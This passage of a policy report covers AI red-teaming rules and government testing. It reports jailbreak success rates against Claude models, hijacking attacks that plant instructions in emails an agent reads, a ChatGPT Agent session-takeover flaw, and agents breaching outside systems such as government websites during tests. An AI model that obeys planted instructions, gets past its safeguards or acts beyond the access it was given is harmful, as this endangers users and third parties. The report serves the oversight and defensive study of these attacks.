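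This reply works well for attack techniques but less well for test conditions. Evaluators will need access to a model without its safeguards for as long as developers add safeguards, and the need for independent testers will not go out of date either. The EU could have put these conditions in the Act and left the techniques open. Instead, the conditions are in the code of practice, which companies can decline to sign.

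### American state laws

Colorado and Texas reward companies for red teaming but do not require it. Colorado's 2024 AI law on discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation through adversarial testing, red teaming or certain other means, provided it also followed NIST's risk management framework or a comparable one. The law used NIST's meaning of red teaming, so voluntary federal guidance could have decided a state case. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite, so the original wording is more useful as a model than as a guide to companies' current duties.

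The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm. It also protects a defendant who discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". A separate provision gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the state's attorney general notifies them.

A company that tests for faults creates a record that its opponents can use in court, so a lawyer might reasonably advise it not to test. These defences reduce that risk, but they give a company little added reason to test if it doesn't expect to be sued. Neither state specifies how thorough the testing has to be.

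California and New York rely on published safety frameworks instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they use outside evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and results with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027.

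Neither law requires a developer to red-team its models. But a large developer in California must follow its own framework, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not. If a developer commits in its framework to expert red teaming before every release, skipping it can break the law. This goes further than the White House commitments, which had no penalty, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, such as "appropriate testing", which is hard to violate.

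The Illinois legislature tried to deal with this by adding outside checks in SB 315, which it passed in 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent third-party audits as the bill's main difference from the California and New York laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

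### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, would replace much of this with a federal system. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes heavier duties on larger companies.

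| Developer | Size, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, including risk assessments and results; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
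| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier checks whether the framework and the company's other measures are good enough. California's approach lacks this second check. Verifiers send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a bad one. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to about 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

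Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier estimates a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $100 million, so a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits would pass easily. The bill does not require verifiers to multiply in this way, but any version of the test depends on a probability that red teaming can barely estimate. A red team can show that an attack works, but it has much more trouble showing how often someone will try it.

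The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be agreeable. The bill's main safeguard is that the Commerce Department can revoke a verifier's licence, including when a model the verifier approved turns out to be inadequately protected. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that this lets competing verifiers improve their methods while keeping them accountable. However, the bill weakens the threat by shielding verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Industry critics of the June draft worried instead that the auditing would be too strict, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

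The bill mentions red teaming only once, in a section that limits state law. That section would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose red-teaming results about catastrophic risks, along with new duties on auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether California could keep enforcing SB 53. The federal duties would not specify red teaming, so a developer could meet them with any other kind of evaluation that its auditors and verifier accepted.

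Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Trahan and two more sponsors from each party. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models. Such rules bear directly on testing, and Lau and colleagues reported that AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during companies' tests.

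Congress has not passed the bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other or overlapping AI measures had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would make outside testing mandatory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators would change red teaming most, because they could see earlier versions of the model than the one a company hands to visiting testers, and could notice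 what the company chose not to test.

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also points to an accord that leading AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September, which recommended similar steps across the industry. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord is voluntary.

Amodei had already called for slower AI development in a September essay. Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the five principles one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and complains that Amodei does more to assert than to argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

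Mandatory testing could also favour the largest companies, since a testing programme that is a minor expense for Anthropic could put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers can reduce that problem with size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act, which exempt small companies from the audits. A law that adopts one company's existing practice as the standard is harder to guard against. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to voluntary pacing than to a statute, because under a statute officials could require tests that Anthropic would rather not run.

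## What have government institutes tested, and what did they find?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 so that governments could test the most capable models themselves instead of relying on companies' reports. Their published results show that models are getting better at tasks such as hacking, and that skilled testers have usually found ways past the safeguards. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or delay its release, and the American one stopped publishing its findings in 2026.

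### Origins and access

The British government announced its institute at the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute the same week, and it became part of NIST. The British institute, which called itself UK AISI, has listed its subjects as cyber, chemical and biological misuse, what models can do autonomously, and how well safeguards work.

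The US and UK institutes rely on companies to give them access to models voluntarily, while the EU's AI Office can demand it. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Because a developer that dislikes how one test went can refuse the next, both institutes have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

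### One test from start to finish

The two institutes first published a joint test in November 2024, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but few government tests are publicly documented in as much detail.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic gave both institutes access to the model for an unspecified "limited period" before its release, and the institutes' own engineers and scientists tested it. They chose four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. In the first three, they asked the model questions with known answers, set it practical tasks, and had experts watch it work. They used red teaming only to test the safeguards.

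In their full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that staff first did a trial run on a small set of tasks, read the results by hand, and fixed anything that had held the model back unfairly. They then ran the full set and reviewed the results. The trial run matters because a model can fail a hacking task merely by misunderstanding how to use a tool, and testers who missed this would think the model less dangerous than it is.

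For the practical tasks, the institutes turned the model into an agent, which could take a series of actions with software tools. A program sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with its next action, and the program carried out the action inside an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

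The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October. Anthropic alone decided to release it, and the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. The findings became public four weeks after the release.

The test of OpenAI's o1 in December followed the same pattern but did not cover safeguards. In their full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Specialists from the NSA and three other federal bodies helped the US institute, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) confirms that the institutes tested the model but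 does not include their results.

### What the models could do

The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table shows the main scores.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
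| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third row, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved. The 46% for o1 in the second row comes from the full report, while NIST's summary gives 36%.

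Many of the gaps are small. On the 40 public hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model 14, so they differed by one challenge. The institutes estimated their uncertainty from how much scores varied between tasks. For a model that solves 45% of 40 challenges, the standard error is roughly

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points. The ten-point lead of o1 is therefore not much larger than the margin of error. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that had defeated them all, which is better evidence of a real difference than the averages are.

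The scores also seem to depend on the set-up. In the UK institute's December hacking test, the best comparison model scored 46%. The highest score the institute had reported in November was 36%, even though that exercise had included all the comparison models. A different agent design, scoring method or choice of models for that test could explain the rise. Any of these would be a reason not to rank models on gaps of a few points.

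Only the US institute published its biology findings. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, and compared Sonnet's results with existing scores from PhD-level experts. Without tools, Sonnet did worse than the experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it only without tools would have made it look less capable. Even these results may be too low, because the institutes spent far less on running the models than a person would have cost for the same work.

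### Whether the safeguards held

The tests above measured what a model can do when it complies with requests. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and whether it still refuses when someone uses a jailbreak, an input designed to get past the safeguards. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Safeguards matter more for strong models, since a weak model may pose little danger even without them.

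The UK institute first tested the new Sonnet with an attack it had developed against the previous version and had not adapted. The old model had complied with 98.7% of requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful questions. The new model complied with 77.8% on a single attempt. With five attempts per request, the testers got at least one compliant answer to 97.8% of the requests. The attack did not make the model noticeably less capable, as its score on hard science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

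Sonnet was also vulnerable when it worked as an agent. A simple template raised the share of harmful tasks it complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. Another known attack, given 20 attempts per request, succeeded on 19% of requests, down from 53% on the older model. The US institute tested four attacks and had a language model rate how helpful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but under each attack at least half scored 4 or 5.

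*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, calls the questions these results raise "alarming". The results show that the safeguards had serious flaws, but not how much harm those flaws could cause, because the UK institute's question-and-answer tests measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate. The institutes also found the results consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, so the results are not evidence that Anthropic was unusually careless.

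Red teaming can prove that a system has a flaw, but not that it has none. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that this kind of attempt succeeds less than about 1% of the time. A 1% success rate would still mean 10,000 successes for a product that receives a million such attempts. The calculation also doesn't cover methods that the testers never thought of, which might work every time. The institutes expected users to find better ways past Sonnet's safeguards, since users would have more time.

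How much evidence a failed search provides depends on the access the company granted. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the first version of that model, argues that the UK institute probably had only shallow access to it, and contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

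### Later results

The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed about a tenth of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2025 they completed about half, and one model had completed tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience.

Safeguards had improved too, though unevenly. For two models released six months apart, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to break the first one's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's. The extra time would deter a casual user more than a well-funded group. In every system they tested, the experts still found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests.

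In January 2025 the US institute published tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. The best existing attack on an agent using the upgraded Sonnet worked 11% of the time. After red teamers developed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. A test limited to known attacks would therefore have badly underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

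The US institute has also tested Chinese models, which it can do without the developer's agreement when the weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department promotes American technology, so outside checks would be useful, and other researchers can run them by downloading the same DeepSeek models. The 8% figure applies to one common technique, and the UK institute's results suggest that more determined attackers would have succeeded much more often.

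The newest published figures come from Scale AI, which worked with the US institute on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question. Answering is not always a failure, because most people who ask how to make a compound have good reasons. More worryingly, the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

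### Findings that led to fixes

Companies have described several fixes they made after the institutes' work. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the US institute had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. An intruder could combine these with a hijacking attack to control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes.

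Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Testers from the two institutes had found a universal jailbreak against its safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching the single weakness. These accounts are good evidence that the testing can make products safer, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because the companies choose which repairs to describe and have little reason to publicise a warning they ignored.

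In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. David Sacks said it did so because Anthropic had been slow to deal with a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Amodei disputed that the bypass was a jailbreak. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. The threat of losing sales made Anthropic act on a finding it disputed, which a voluntary testing agreement can't do.

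### From AISI to CAISSI

Britain and the United States have both shifted their institutes' focus towards national security. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. That June, Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

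The Trump administration became more interested in testing as models improved. In May 2026 NIST announced that a new task force from several agencies would evaluate leading models before their release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. By late October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

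The centre was poorly equipped for this work. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has since filled in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

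It also has no statute of its own, so an administration can easily reorganise it. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

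During 2026 the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Security concerns can justify withholding some results, but not all of them. A detailed account of how testers broke a model could help criminals do the same before the company fixes it, and companies may share more information if they trust the government to keep it private. In 2024 the institutes hid the details of their attacks, and the UK institute withheld its biology findings, but they still told the public that the safeguards had failed. Without even a summary, customers can't compare products and other scientists can't find mistakes in the tests.

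In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

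Critics told the agency they feared that politics would influence the centre's judgements and that officials might soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

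Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, but the halt to publication makes such a change much harder to detect. If the centre still released its methods and main results, outsiders could notice when a conclusion did not match the data, even if a president's aides supervised the centre.

### The request to test in America first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from Cairncross's office, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this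 was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the arrangement. One was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, which makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The other was that the companies were American, which has little to do with security. The arrangement would have made the better-funded UK institute wait for the US institute, which had an eighth of its budget. The US institute would also have lost some help, since one of the four attacks it used on Sonnet in 2024 was a private one that the UK institute had developed.

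The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of that report, said representatives of Trump and the two companies had not immediately commented. The reversal lets American developers share models with the UK institute before release but doesn't require them to.
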